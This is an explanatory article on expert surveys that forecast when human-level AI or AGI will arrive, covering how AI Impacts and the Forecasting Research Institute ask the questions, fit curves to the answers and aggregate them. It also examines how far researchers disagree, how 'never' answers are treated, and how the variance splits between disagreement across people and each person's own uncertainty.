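# How far AI researchers disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, and what that disagreement implies

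## How the surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive

Since at least 2009, researchers have surveyed AI specialists about human-level AI, asking when machines will be able to do all, or nearly all, of the work that people do. The public usually hears the result as a single year, such as 2047. That year comes from the October 2023 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), whose respondents, taken together, gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by then. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the survey four times since 2016.

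The individual answers behind the 2047 date range from a few years to several centuries, and some respondents wrote "never". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 editions, describes a wide range of predictions in both years. 2047 is the year when an average of many probability curves crosses 50%, and an individual respondent's view may be far from it. How much the disagreement matters depends first on what AI Impacts asked and how it turned the answers into a date.

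### Two definitions of human-level AI

People discussing this subject often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, but each survey that uses the term defines it differently. AI Impacts instead asks about two milestones with fixed wordings.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. They are also asked to judge feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could outperform every surgeon at lower cost would count even if no hospital bought one. HLMI would not have arrived if people remained better or cheaper at even one task, so "human-level" is a loose label for machines that must surpass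 people at all of them.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) is defined in terms of occupations rather than tasks. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The same exclusions apply.

The 2023 answers put even odds on HLMI by 2047 but on FAOL only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same on paper. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences in how the questions were presented. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate dates for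 the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. AI Impacts also randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the gap does not show individual researchers contradicting themselves. In 2023 it analysed 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

### Two ways of asking for a date

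Each respondent in these surveys completes three pairs, each made up of a probability and a time. AI Impacts fixes one half of each pair in advance, and the respondent supplies the other.

In a fixed-probabilities question, respondents say how many years it will take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In a fixed-years question, they estimate the probability of reaching the milestone within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The HLMI version uses 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early edition, which AI Impacts has kept so that the editions remain comparable. Each respondent gets one format, chosen at random, for the whole survey.

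A hypothetical respondent gets the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI in October 2023. She answers that there is a 10% chance within 5 years (by 2028), a 50% chance within 20 (by 2043) and a 90% chance within 50 (by 2073). A newspaper would report 2043, but the 45-year gap between her first and last dates is at least as informative about her view.

### From three answers to a curve

Her three pairs are points on a cumulative curve, which shows for each future date the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The curve can never fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2060. AI Impacts therefore threw out answers that gave a later date a lower probability.

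Three points leave the rest of the curve open, so AI Impacts fills it in with a standard shape, the gamma distribution. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and gives the probability of arrival within *t* years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve cannot in general pass exactly through three points, but it can come close. For the invented respondent, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.6 years give 10.4% at 5 years, 50.8% at 20 and 89.0% at 50.

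The curve also puts the chance of HLMI at about 25% within 10 years and 81% within 40, though she gave neither figure. If she had been randomly assigned the fixed-years question instead and answered with perfect consistency, she would have said roughly 25%, 50% and 80%, and the fitted curve would have been almost the same. Real respondents are less consistent, and the fixed-years question produces systematically later dates.

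The fitting involves two assumptions that matter for the long-range dates. The first is that every respondent's probability eventually climbs to 100%, so the fitted gamma curve cannot represent a researcher who sees a one-in-five chance that HLMI never comes. The second is that the curve still holds beyond the last year on the form. Someone who gives FAOL a 20% chance within 50 years has not said when it reaches 50%, so that date comes from the curve's mathematical shape. This affects FAOL in particular. Its date in the 2023 survey was 93 years away, so the curve's height at that point is an extrapolation for everyone who got the fixed-years format.

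When a respondent answered "never" in 2023, AI Impacts replaced the answer with 100,000,000 years. In 2022, it used the largest number any other respondent had given. If a person answered "never" for all three probabilities in 2023, the resulting curve stays practically at zero for many centuries.

AI Impacts then combines the individual curves into one forecast by averaging their probabilities at each date, according to its summary of the 2023 survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The headline year is when the averaged curve reaches 50%. Other ways of combining the curves would give other years.

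### Reading a percentile

Percentiles describe the respondents' own answers, without averaging them. Suppose nine people answer the fixed-probabilities question, and the times they give for a 50% chance of HLMI are, in order, 3, 8, 12, 15, 20, 30, 45 and 100 years, and "never". The middle answer, 20 years, is the 50th percentile, or median. The 25th percentile, a quarter of the way along the list, is 12 years, and the 75th, three quarters of the way along, is 45 years. The middle half of the answers therefore spans 33 years.

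Percentiles are useful because extreme answers don't distort them. If the last person changed "never" to 120 years, none of the three figures would change, but the average of the nine answers, with "never" coded as in 2023, would fall from about 11 million years to 39 years.

The range from 12 to 45 years measures between-person disagreement, or how far the nine people differ from one another. Within-person uncertainty is the spread inside a single forecast. For example, the invented respondent's fitted curve puts half of the probability between about 10 and 34 years from now. If all nine people gave her exact answers, they would agree completely, but each would still be very unsure.

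### The four editions

The table gives the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50% for each milestone, with editions dated by when researchers answered.

| Answers given | Respondents | Venues sampled | Response rate | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | NeurIPS, ICML | somewhat higher than in 2023 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | NeurIPS, ICML | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
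| October 2023 | 2,778 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 (after screening) | the same six | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

NeurIPS and ICML are leading machine-learning conferences. ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI are other AI conferences, and JMLR is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The figures for the first three editions come mainly from Grace and colleagues, and those for December 2024 from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site that reported the results when they came out.

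Sources differ by a year on the 2022 entry for HLMI. Portfolio gives 2059, while the journal article gives 2060, the figure AI Impacts published for that edition. The difference is too small to matter and may be only rounding, since the article also describes the 2022 forecast as 37 years ahead, which makes 2059.

Survey results are often published long after respondents give their answers. The journal article on the 2022 and 2023 editions came out in October 2025, although AI Impacts had released the 2023 results more than a year earlier. The December 2024 answers were not published until September 2026. By then, the opinions behind the 2042 figure were 21 months old, and respondents had given them before seeing any of the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026.

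Respondents think in years from the present, so the forecasts are also useful to read as waiting times. The forecast wait for HLMI was 45 years in 2016 and 18 years at the end of 2024. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date hardly moved, and the wait shortened mostly because six years had passed. The largest single change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL.

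The change of venues in 2023 probably did not cause that shift. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

### Who answers

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from the chosen venues, except in 2022, when it wrote to a random half. For the 2023 edition, it found addresses for 20,066 people who had published in 2022, of which 18,459 worked. It offered each respondent $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised participation, and it described the subject only as the future of AI progress to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on AI risk. The respondents are experts on building AI, but few specialize in forecasting it. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human machines.

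The response rate was 15%, and the other 85% may think differently. In *FAQ*, her defence of the method, Grace answers that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get a response rate of about 10%, and that AI Impacts looked up the demographic details of many who had not replied. It found some imbalances. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expect HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would have given a somewhat earlier date. Authors with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. But demographic checks cannot detect whether researchers who responded hold different opinions from those of the same age, country and seniority who did not.

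The response rate for the December 2024 edition is harder to judge. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, hence the 10% response rate. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving the 1,580 respondents in the title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Nearly a quarter of the responses came from people outside the intended population. Some of those who did not respond must have been outside it too, so the rate among the intended authors could be somewhat above or below 10%.

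The survey team also thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable systems, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect HLMI earlier than academics do, 2042 is too late as a summary of the whole field. They plausibly do, since the heads of these companies expect much faster progress than outside experts do, but the research staff's views may differ from those of the executives. The sample represents neither the AI industry nor all AI experts.

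### A panel that answers repeatedly

ESPAI draws up a new list of authors for each edition, so results may change between editions because different people responded as well as because respondents changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has instead questioned a standing panel repeatedly since 2025. The institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in past forecasting contests. The round that opened on 20 April 2026 asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the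 median member of the public by 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Some LEAP questions are easy to misread because they ask panelists to predict what the panel itself will conclude. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this form where no measurement could settle the matter. For example, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two figures can differ widely, because a panelist who felt certain that progress would be rapid might still expect most colleagues to describe it otherwise.

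## How far apart individual answers are

AI Impacts reported that individual respondents to its October 2023 survey "disagreed a lot" about both HLMI and FAOL. The raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging, show this disagreement most clearly. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote new analysis code for the survey, tabulated them in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), which gives the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile for each question. The middle 70% of answers lie between the two outer figures, and the other 30% lie at or beyond them.

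### What respondents wrote in 2023

The first table covers respondents who received the fixed-probabilities question.

| Milestone and probability | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% likely | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| HLMI, 50% likely | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| HLMI, 90% likely | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| FAOL, 10% likely | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
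| FAOL, 50% likely | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |
| FAOL, 90% likely | 35 years | 100 years | 500 years |

With years counted from October 2023, the middle 70% of individual dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) run from 2030 to 2073, with a median of 2043. For full automation of labor (FAOL), they run from 2043 to 2223, with a median of 2093. The aggregate dates for both milestones are earlier in the December 2024 edition, so its individual answers are probably somewhat earlier too.

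The 10% and 90% rows show that some respondents expect HLMI to be very likely by a date when others still think it improbable. About one in seven thought it would be 90% likely within 15 years, by 2038, while about as many thought it would take at least 20 years to become even 10% likely. The gap is wider for FAOL, with respondents at one end expecting a 90% chance within 35 years and those at the other expecting a 10% chance to take at least 100 years.

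The second table covers the fixed-years question.

| Milestone and period | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The middle 70% of answers range from a 4% to a 75% chance of HLMI by 2043, and from 10% to 95% by 2063. A researcher who gives it a 4% chance by 2043 can reasonably treat it as a remote possibility when planning a career or advising a government, while one who gives it 75% has to treat it as the expected case.

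Respondents agree most closely on the chance of FAOL within ten years, which at least half of them put at zero. But that answer is little evidence of when they do expect it, since two people can both give 0% for the next decade while one expects FAOL in 2050 and the other in 2300.

The fixed-years question produces later dates here too. The median respondent in the first table gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median answer in the second reaches 50% only for the 40-year period. Adamczewski mentions the objection that, if answers depend so heavily on the form of the question, expert opinion might be unstable rather than divided. This objection has some force against any range that mixes formats, but much less against the tables above, because everyone counted in a given row answered the same question in the same format.

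Adamczewski also combined HLMI with FAOL answers, and fixed-years with fixed-probabilities answers, then looked at the probability of full automation by 2048 on each person's curve. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. He chose to show the middle half in his main chart because a band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole plot.

Respondents disagreed widely even about single occupations, so the width of these ranges is probably not due only to the difficulty of picturing "every task" or "every occupation". When asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do the whole job of a retail salesperson by 2043, the middle half of respondents gave answers from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 10% to 98%. For 2073, more than a quarter answered 100%.

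### Why the average number of years is useless

Adamczewski's tables also give the mean of each set of answers. The mean for a 50% chance of HLMI is 1,310 years, although the median is 20. The mean for FAOL is 784,000 years for a 50% chance and about a million for a 90% chance. Our species is perhaps 300,000 years old, so these means can't summarize what AI researchers expect.

A handful of answers produced the very large means, because each "never" counts as 100,000,000 years. Of the 774 answers on full automation of labor (FAOL), about half, or 387, should have been in the fixed-probabilities format. One "never" among 387 answers raises the mean by about 258,000 years, whatever the other 386 people wrote.

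Reversing the same arithmetic gives an estimate of how many people answered "never". A mean of 784,000 years across 387 answers implies a total of about 303 million years, which is about what three "never" answers would contribute. The mean for a 90% chance of FAOL implies about four such answers. So does the mean for a 90% chance of HLMI, which is 457,000 years across roughly 857 answers in this format. The mean of 1,310 years for a 50% chance of HLMI is too small to include even one "never", and a single answer of a million years would account for most of it. These estimates assume that AI Impacts split respondents evenly between the formats and that Adamczewski kept its coding of "never". If they are right, about one respondent in a hundred or fewer determined each of these averages.

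The median avoids this problem, and averaging probabilities limits it, since no one can answer more than 100%. The mean probability of HLMI within 20 years is 34.7%, close to the median of 30%. The gap is larger for FAOL within 50 years, where the mean is about 25% and the median is 10%. A gap like that occurs when most people give low probabilities and a minority give very high ones.

### The shape of the disagreement

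The answers about HLMI are skewed towards late dates. The median time until even odds of HLMI is 20 years, while the 15th percentile is 13 years lower and the 85th is 30 years higher. Some skew is inevitable, because answers can't be below zero years but have no upper limit.

Measured as ratios, though, the range is close to symmetrical. The median HLMI answer of 20 years is 2.9 times the 15th percentile, and the 85th percentile is 2.5 times the median. For FAOL the ratios are 3.5 and 2.9. The middle 70% of answers therefore run from roughly a third of the median wait to three times it. When researchers expect a milestone to be further away, their answers will differ by more years, even if the ratios between them are no larger. The FAOL range spans 180 years and the HLMI range 43 partly because the typical FAOL answer is so much later.

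Adamczewski compared the probability of FAOL on each respondent's curve by several calendar years. By 2040 or 2060, a large majority of the probabilities are very low and a small minority are high. By 2080, one large cluster is near zero and another is near 100%, and the same is true by 2100. He describes opinion at that point as extremely polarised. By 2500, most of the probabilities are near 100%, but a substantial minority are still well below it.

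This pattern can arise even when nobody holds an unusual view. Suppose one researcher's probability of FAOL climbs from 10% in 2040 to 90% in 2065, and another's makes the same climb between 2150 and 2250. Both curves are close to zero in 2030 and close to 100% in 2300, but in 2100 the first is close to 100% while the second is still close to zero. Answers for the intermediate years form two clusters whenever many people's curves climb quickly compared with the gaps between their dates.

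Adamczewski found a milder version of the same progression for HLMI, without strong polarisation in any year. Most researchers' dates for HLMI are closer together, so more of their curves are partway up at the same time.

The two FAOL clusters deserve some caution, because AI Impacts did not ask anyone directly about 2080 or 2100. The last year in the fixed-years question was 2073, and only about 15% of those respondents gave FAOL a probability of 60% or more by then. In the fixed-probabilities group, at least 15% gave 2058 or earlier as the year when FAOL would have a 90% chance of having arrived. The cluster near certainty therefore probably draws more heavily on the fixed-probabilities group, and combining the formats makes opinion look more divided than it does within either one.

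The fitted curves may also exaggerate how sure people are. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the gamma curve AI Impacts fitted to that person's answers gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the data. Replacing the gamma with a curve that passes through all three of a person's answers barely changed the aggregate forecast. However, such errors can distort a histogram of individual probabilities more than an average.

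### "Never" as an answer

A researcher who answers "never" may mean that human-level AI is impossible. But in a fixed-probabilities question, which asks when the chance of human-level AI will reach a given level, "never" beside 90% means only that the chance will always stay below 90%. Someone who gives that answer may still think human-level AI is more likely than not.

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups by what year they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to exist with each of several fixed probabilities. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports 170 replies from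 about 550 invitations. The survey defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is an easier milestone than the one AI Impacts uses. For each probability, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

Only 2 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" when asked by what year there would be a 10% chance of HLMI. Seven (4.1%) ticked it for a 50% chance, and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. Yet nearly 18% of respondents, when shown a list of research approaches, selected the statement that no method would ever contribute to building HLMI. Most of them must still have named a year for a 10% chance, so the amount of outright scepticism in the survey depends on which question you look at.

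Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Their median year for a 90% chance of human-level AI, 2075, is based only on the 142 people who named a year. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than every dated answer would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which is probably a later year.

Excluding the "never" answers, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their mean, was 59 years for a 10% chance, 153 years for a 50% chance and 396 years for a 90% chance. Like the mean, it is very sensitive to extreme answers. A single reply of "3500" among 163 otherwise identical ones would produce a standard deviation of more than 100 years. The 153-year figure is therefore good evidence of a long tail, but it doesn't reliably show how far apart two ordinary respondents were. Comparing the four groups is more informative.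 Their median years for a 50% chance all fell between 2040 and 2050, but the standard deviation within each group was at least 110 years, so knowing someone's group would have helped very little in guessing their date.

The ESPAI format has no box for "never", but respondents can type the word, and its effect depends on where they type it. Suppose the invented respondent from the first section, whose three answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, instead writes "never" for the 90% chance. She does so because she thinks there is a fair possibility that some tasks will always be beyond machines. AI Impacts converts that answer to 100,000,000 years and fits the gamma curve with the smallest squared errors in probability.

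A curve that passes through her first two answers reaches 100% long before the year 100,000,000, where she said 90%, so it misses her third answer by 10 percentage points. A curve that fit her third answer would have to stay almost flat for millions of years, and it would miss each of the first two by nearly 20 points. The fitting procedure therefore selects the first curve, which passes 99% within about a century and is almost the same curve she would have received for writing "50 years". The results therefore don't reflect her doubt about whether HLMI will ever arrive. This is consistent with the poorly fitting cases Adamczewski saw, where the gamma curve matched two of a person's answers and missed the 10% or the 90% one.

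In the fixed-years format, a researcher who considers FAOL impossible has to answer 0% for all three periods, but one who expects it in 300 years can give the same answers. At least 15% of respondents gave FAOL no chance within 50 years, and there is no way to tell from their answers how many of them would have said "never".

Many more people have chosen "never" in surveys that offer it on a short list of answers. In 2006, a survey at AI@50, a conference marking 50 years of AI research, asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when superintelligence would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically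 every field. Of the 80 who replied, 25% chose "never" and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" (Walsh, 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*).

Comparing these percentages with the few "never" answers in the 2023 ESPAI can't show that scepticism fell sharply, because the milestones and the respondents differ. A single-choice list also doesn't let respondents give probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence never comes has to choose "never", and the other 40% goes unrecorded.

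Some sceptics may also decline to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, turned down AI Impacts' invitation after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which he pointed out not every AI researcher believes. That assumption appears in questions about HLMI's consequences, not in the timing question. Still, a researcher who rejects it might abandon the whole survey, and we can't tell from one refusal how many others did.

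Walsh surveyed 301 AI and robotics experts in early 2017, asking them to choose from a list of years that ended with "after 2100" and "never". He took the medians from the cumulative distribution of their choices, so "never" counted as later than any date and he didn't have to assign it a number of years. This method works as long as fewer than half of the respondents choose "never". The median year for even odds of human-level AI was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists.

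### Asking whether before asking when

The Forecasting Research Institute used another solution in the LEAP round of April and May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then said when this would happen, assuming that it does. Panelists could therefore express doubts about AGI in the first answer without affecting the second.

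For this question, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a high standard for office work, but unlike HLMI, it doesn't include physical work such as plumbing or surgery.

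The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming agreement, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

The institute gives 2039 and 2065 as the years by which the event has a 25% and a 75% probability of having happened, so the two dates measure the uncertainty within a typical expert's forecast. They don't show that half of the experts gave dates between them, although they look like the percentiles in the 2023 tables. The institute would have published the same figures if all the experts had given exactly 2039, 2050 and 2065, and it could have published them if the experts' middle dates had ranged from 2030 to 2150. The 26-year interval therefore can't be compared with the 43-year range between researchers in the 2023 ESPAI, and it is no evidence that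 LEAP's experts agree more closely.

The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will agree at all. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall probability of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two different questions, and it's possible that no panelist gave both. But they show how a headline of "AGI by 2050" would leave out the doubts of people who think AGI may not come this century.

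### Researchers who think AGI already exists

From 1 to 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% said that it could not be built. These figures come from a Romanian account of the poll, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The remaining 30% or so must have given a later date or no date.

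Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition sets a much lower bar than HLMI because it leaves out physical tasks and possibly many intellectual ones. A researcher could therefore say that AGI exists and, without contradiction, expect HLMI in 2060. Some of the gap between "already here" and "impossible" probably comes from disagreement about what current systems can do, and some from disagreement about how much the definition requires.

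The poll also suggests that respondents reach similar dates through different reasoning. A majority, 52.4%, said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said that it existed already or would within five years. Because these two groups add up to more than the whole sample, at least 19 of the 103 respondents must belong to both, and most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

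The poll is a weak measure of opinion in the field. It had only 103 respondents, so each percentage point is about one person, and the 3.9% who called AGI impossible are four people. Even if the sample were random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Nothing in Playtech's account suggests that it was random. Playtech describes an online survey of people who had written peer-reviewed articles or preprints, 44% of them in Europe, and gives no response rate or method of selection. It also notes that the results are not a consensus of the scientific community. The results are good evidence that some people who publish on AI hold each of the extreme views, but they don't reliably show how common either view is.

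### Forecasts published under a name

Few ESPAI respondents had thought at length about timing, but people who have studied the question and published forecasts also disagree. Grace and colleagues cite several of these forecasts, all made before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Holden Karnofsky's median year, published in 2021, was 2060. Ajeya Cotra's, published in 2022, was 2040. The 2023 forecast from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, was 2043.

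The three dates concern different events. Some of the forecasts in that literature are about AGI, and others are about transformative AI, which could reshape the economy without being general. Karnofsky, Cotra and Samotsvety became known for their forecasts by choosing to publish them, so they aren't a representative sample. Their dates span 20 years, less than half the range for the middle 70% of the 2023 respondents, but three forecasts are far too few to show that studying the question reduces disagreement.

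## What one aggregate date leaves out

An aggregate forecast for human-level AI can span many decades because individual researchers are uncertain, because they disagree with each other, or both. The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the October 2023 survey shows neither the uncertainty nor the disagreement. Even the full curve behind that date combines the two, so readers can't tell how much each contributes to the spread.

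### Two sources of variance

The law of total variance separates them. The variance of a set of dates is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose someone picks one of *N* respondents at random, then draws a date *T* at random from that person's probability curve. Dates drawn this way follow the average of all *N* curves. If respondent *i*'s curve has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ̄ is the average of all the means, then

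Var(T) = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average within-person uncertainty and the second is the between-person disagreement. To see why they add up, we can split the distance from a drawn date to μ̄ into two steps, from the date to the respondent's own mean and from that mean to μ̄. Squaring the sum also produces a cross term, which averages zero because each person's dates average to that person's own mean. Economists apply the same formula to surveys of inflation forecasts, and *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) traces it to Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987).

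Imagine three groups of researchers who all believe that human-level AI will arrive in either 2030 or 2100.

| Group | Individual forecasts | Average individual variance | Variance of individual means | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone gives each date 50% | 1,225 | 0 | 0% |
| B | Half are certain of 2030, half of 2100 | 0 | 1,225 | 100% |
| C | Half give 2030 an 85% chance, half give it 15% | 625 | 600 | 49% |

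In group C, a researcher who gives 2030 an 85% chance and 2100 a 15% chance has a mean date of 2040.5, and one who gives the reverse has a mean of 2089.5. Both means are 24.5 years from the group's mean, and this distance contributes 24.5², or about 600, to the variance. The rest of the variance comes from the 15% chance that each researcher gives to the date they think less likely.

All three groups have a mean of 2065, a standard deviation of 35 years and the same averaged curve, which jumps to 50% in 2030, stays flat for seventy years and jumps to 100% in 2100. If AI Impacts surveyed these groups and reported the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, it would publish 2030 for each of them. But a journalist who interviewed one member of group A would hear the whole group's opinion, while one who interviewed a member of group B would hear only one of the group's two opinions, stated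 with complete confidence.

The formula counts anything that moves a person's mean as disagreement, including a misread question. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* describes a related problem in economic surveys, where the calculation overstates disagreement if forecasters report their probabilities over different ranges or in different intervals. Question wording causes a similar problem in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among people asked the fixed-probabilities question and after 34 years among those asked the fixed-years question. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. The 17-year gap is an effect of the wording, but a variance calculation on the combined answers would count it as disagreement between people. The 2047 date also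 leaves out this gap, because it is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

### How much of the variance is disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has done this calculation for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its paper, published in November 2025, covers the panel's first three rounds, which began that June, and the 339 experts who completed at least one of them. Across all questions that let experts give a range, uncertainty within individual forecasts accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%.

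The calculation includes only questions that asked each panelist for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for a quantity in a named year. One such quantity was the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2030. Others were the share of work hours that generative AI would assist, the best AI score on a set of hard mathematics problems and the share of new drug sales that would come from drugs discovered with AI. The calculation leaves out questions that panelists answered with a single probability, such as whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open problems in mathematics), because an answer such as 60% doesn't include a range.

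None of these questions was about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The even split therefore applies to forecasts of AI's near-term performance and use, mostly for 2040 or earlier, and may not hold for human-level AI.

The institute fitted a curve to each panelist's three percentiles, using a beta distribution for quantities with a floor and a ceiling, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. It then averaged the curves, weighting them so that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists had equal influence as groups, and split the variance of the result. A panelist's three answers leave a quarter of the probability below the lowest figure and a quarter above the highest, so the outer parts of each curve depend on the distribution the institute chose. This is a weakness because variance is calculated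 from squared distances, which makes it especially sensitive to those outer parts. The institute warns that its results may be less reliable there.

In the raw answers about work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The median of their 25th percentiles was 9% and that of their 75th percentiles was 28%, so a typical expert's own range was almost as wide as the range across experts. This agrees well with the fitted curves, which attribute 47% of the variance on this question to disagreement.

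The split between disagreement and uncertainty within individual forecasts varies by question and by year. Disagreement's share of the variance rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030 in forecasts of work hours, but fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040 in forecasts about drug discovery. The split also depends on who answers. Among members of the public, uncertainty within individual forecasts explained only 37% of the variance overall. On driverless cars in 2030, half of the public's median forecasts lay between 5% and 29%, a range of 24 percentage points, while the typical respondent's own range was only 15 points wide.

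Eliminating the differences between the experts' means would remove nearly half of the variance in the averaged forecast for work hours in 2030, but it would narrow the forecast by only about a quarter, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The averaged curve has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If all the experts moved to the same mean and kept their own uncertainty, that would fall to about 16 points.

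The same arithmetic shows how much a typical expert's range can leave out. In the LEAP round of April and May 2026, the typical expert's 25% and 75% dates for AGI were 26 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on that round does not report how much of the variance came from disagreement between experts, but if half of it did there too, the same range on an averaged curve would be about 37 years wide.

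The raw answers from the 2023 ESPAI allow a rough estimate of how much of the total variance in forecasts of human-level AI (HLMI) comes from disagreement between respondents rather than each respondent's own uncertainty. The calculation uses the logarithms of the waiting times, because the answers differ by ratios more than by fixed numbers of years, and assumes that these logarithms follow a bell curve. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 50 years for a 90% chance. On a bell curve these points lie 2.56 standard deviations apart, so a respondent with that range has a standard deviation of ln(50/5)/2.56, or 0.90. Across respondents, the middle 70% of waits for a 50% chance ran from 7 to 50 years. Those points lie 2.07 standard deviations apart, which gives a standard deviation of 0.95. Squaring both figures to get variances puts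 disagreement at about 53% of the total.

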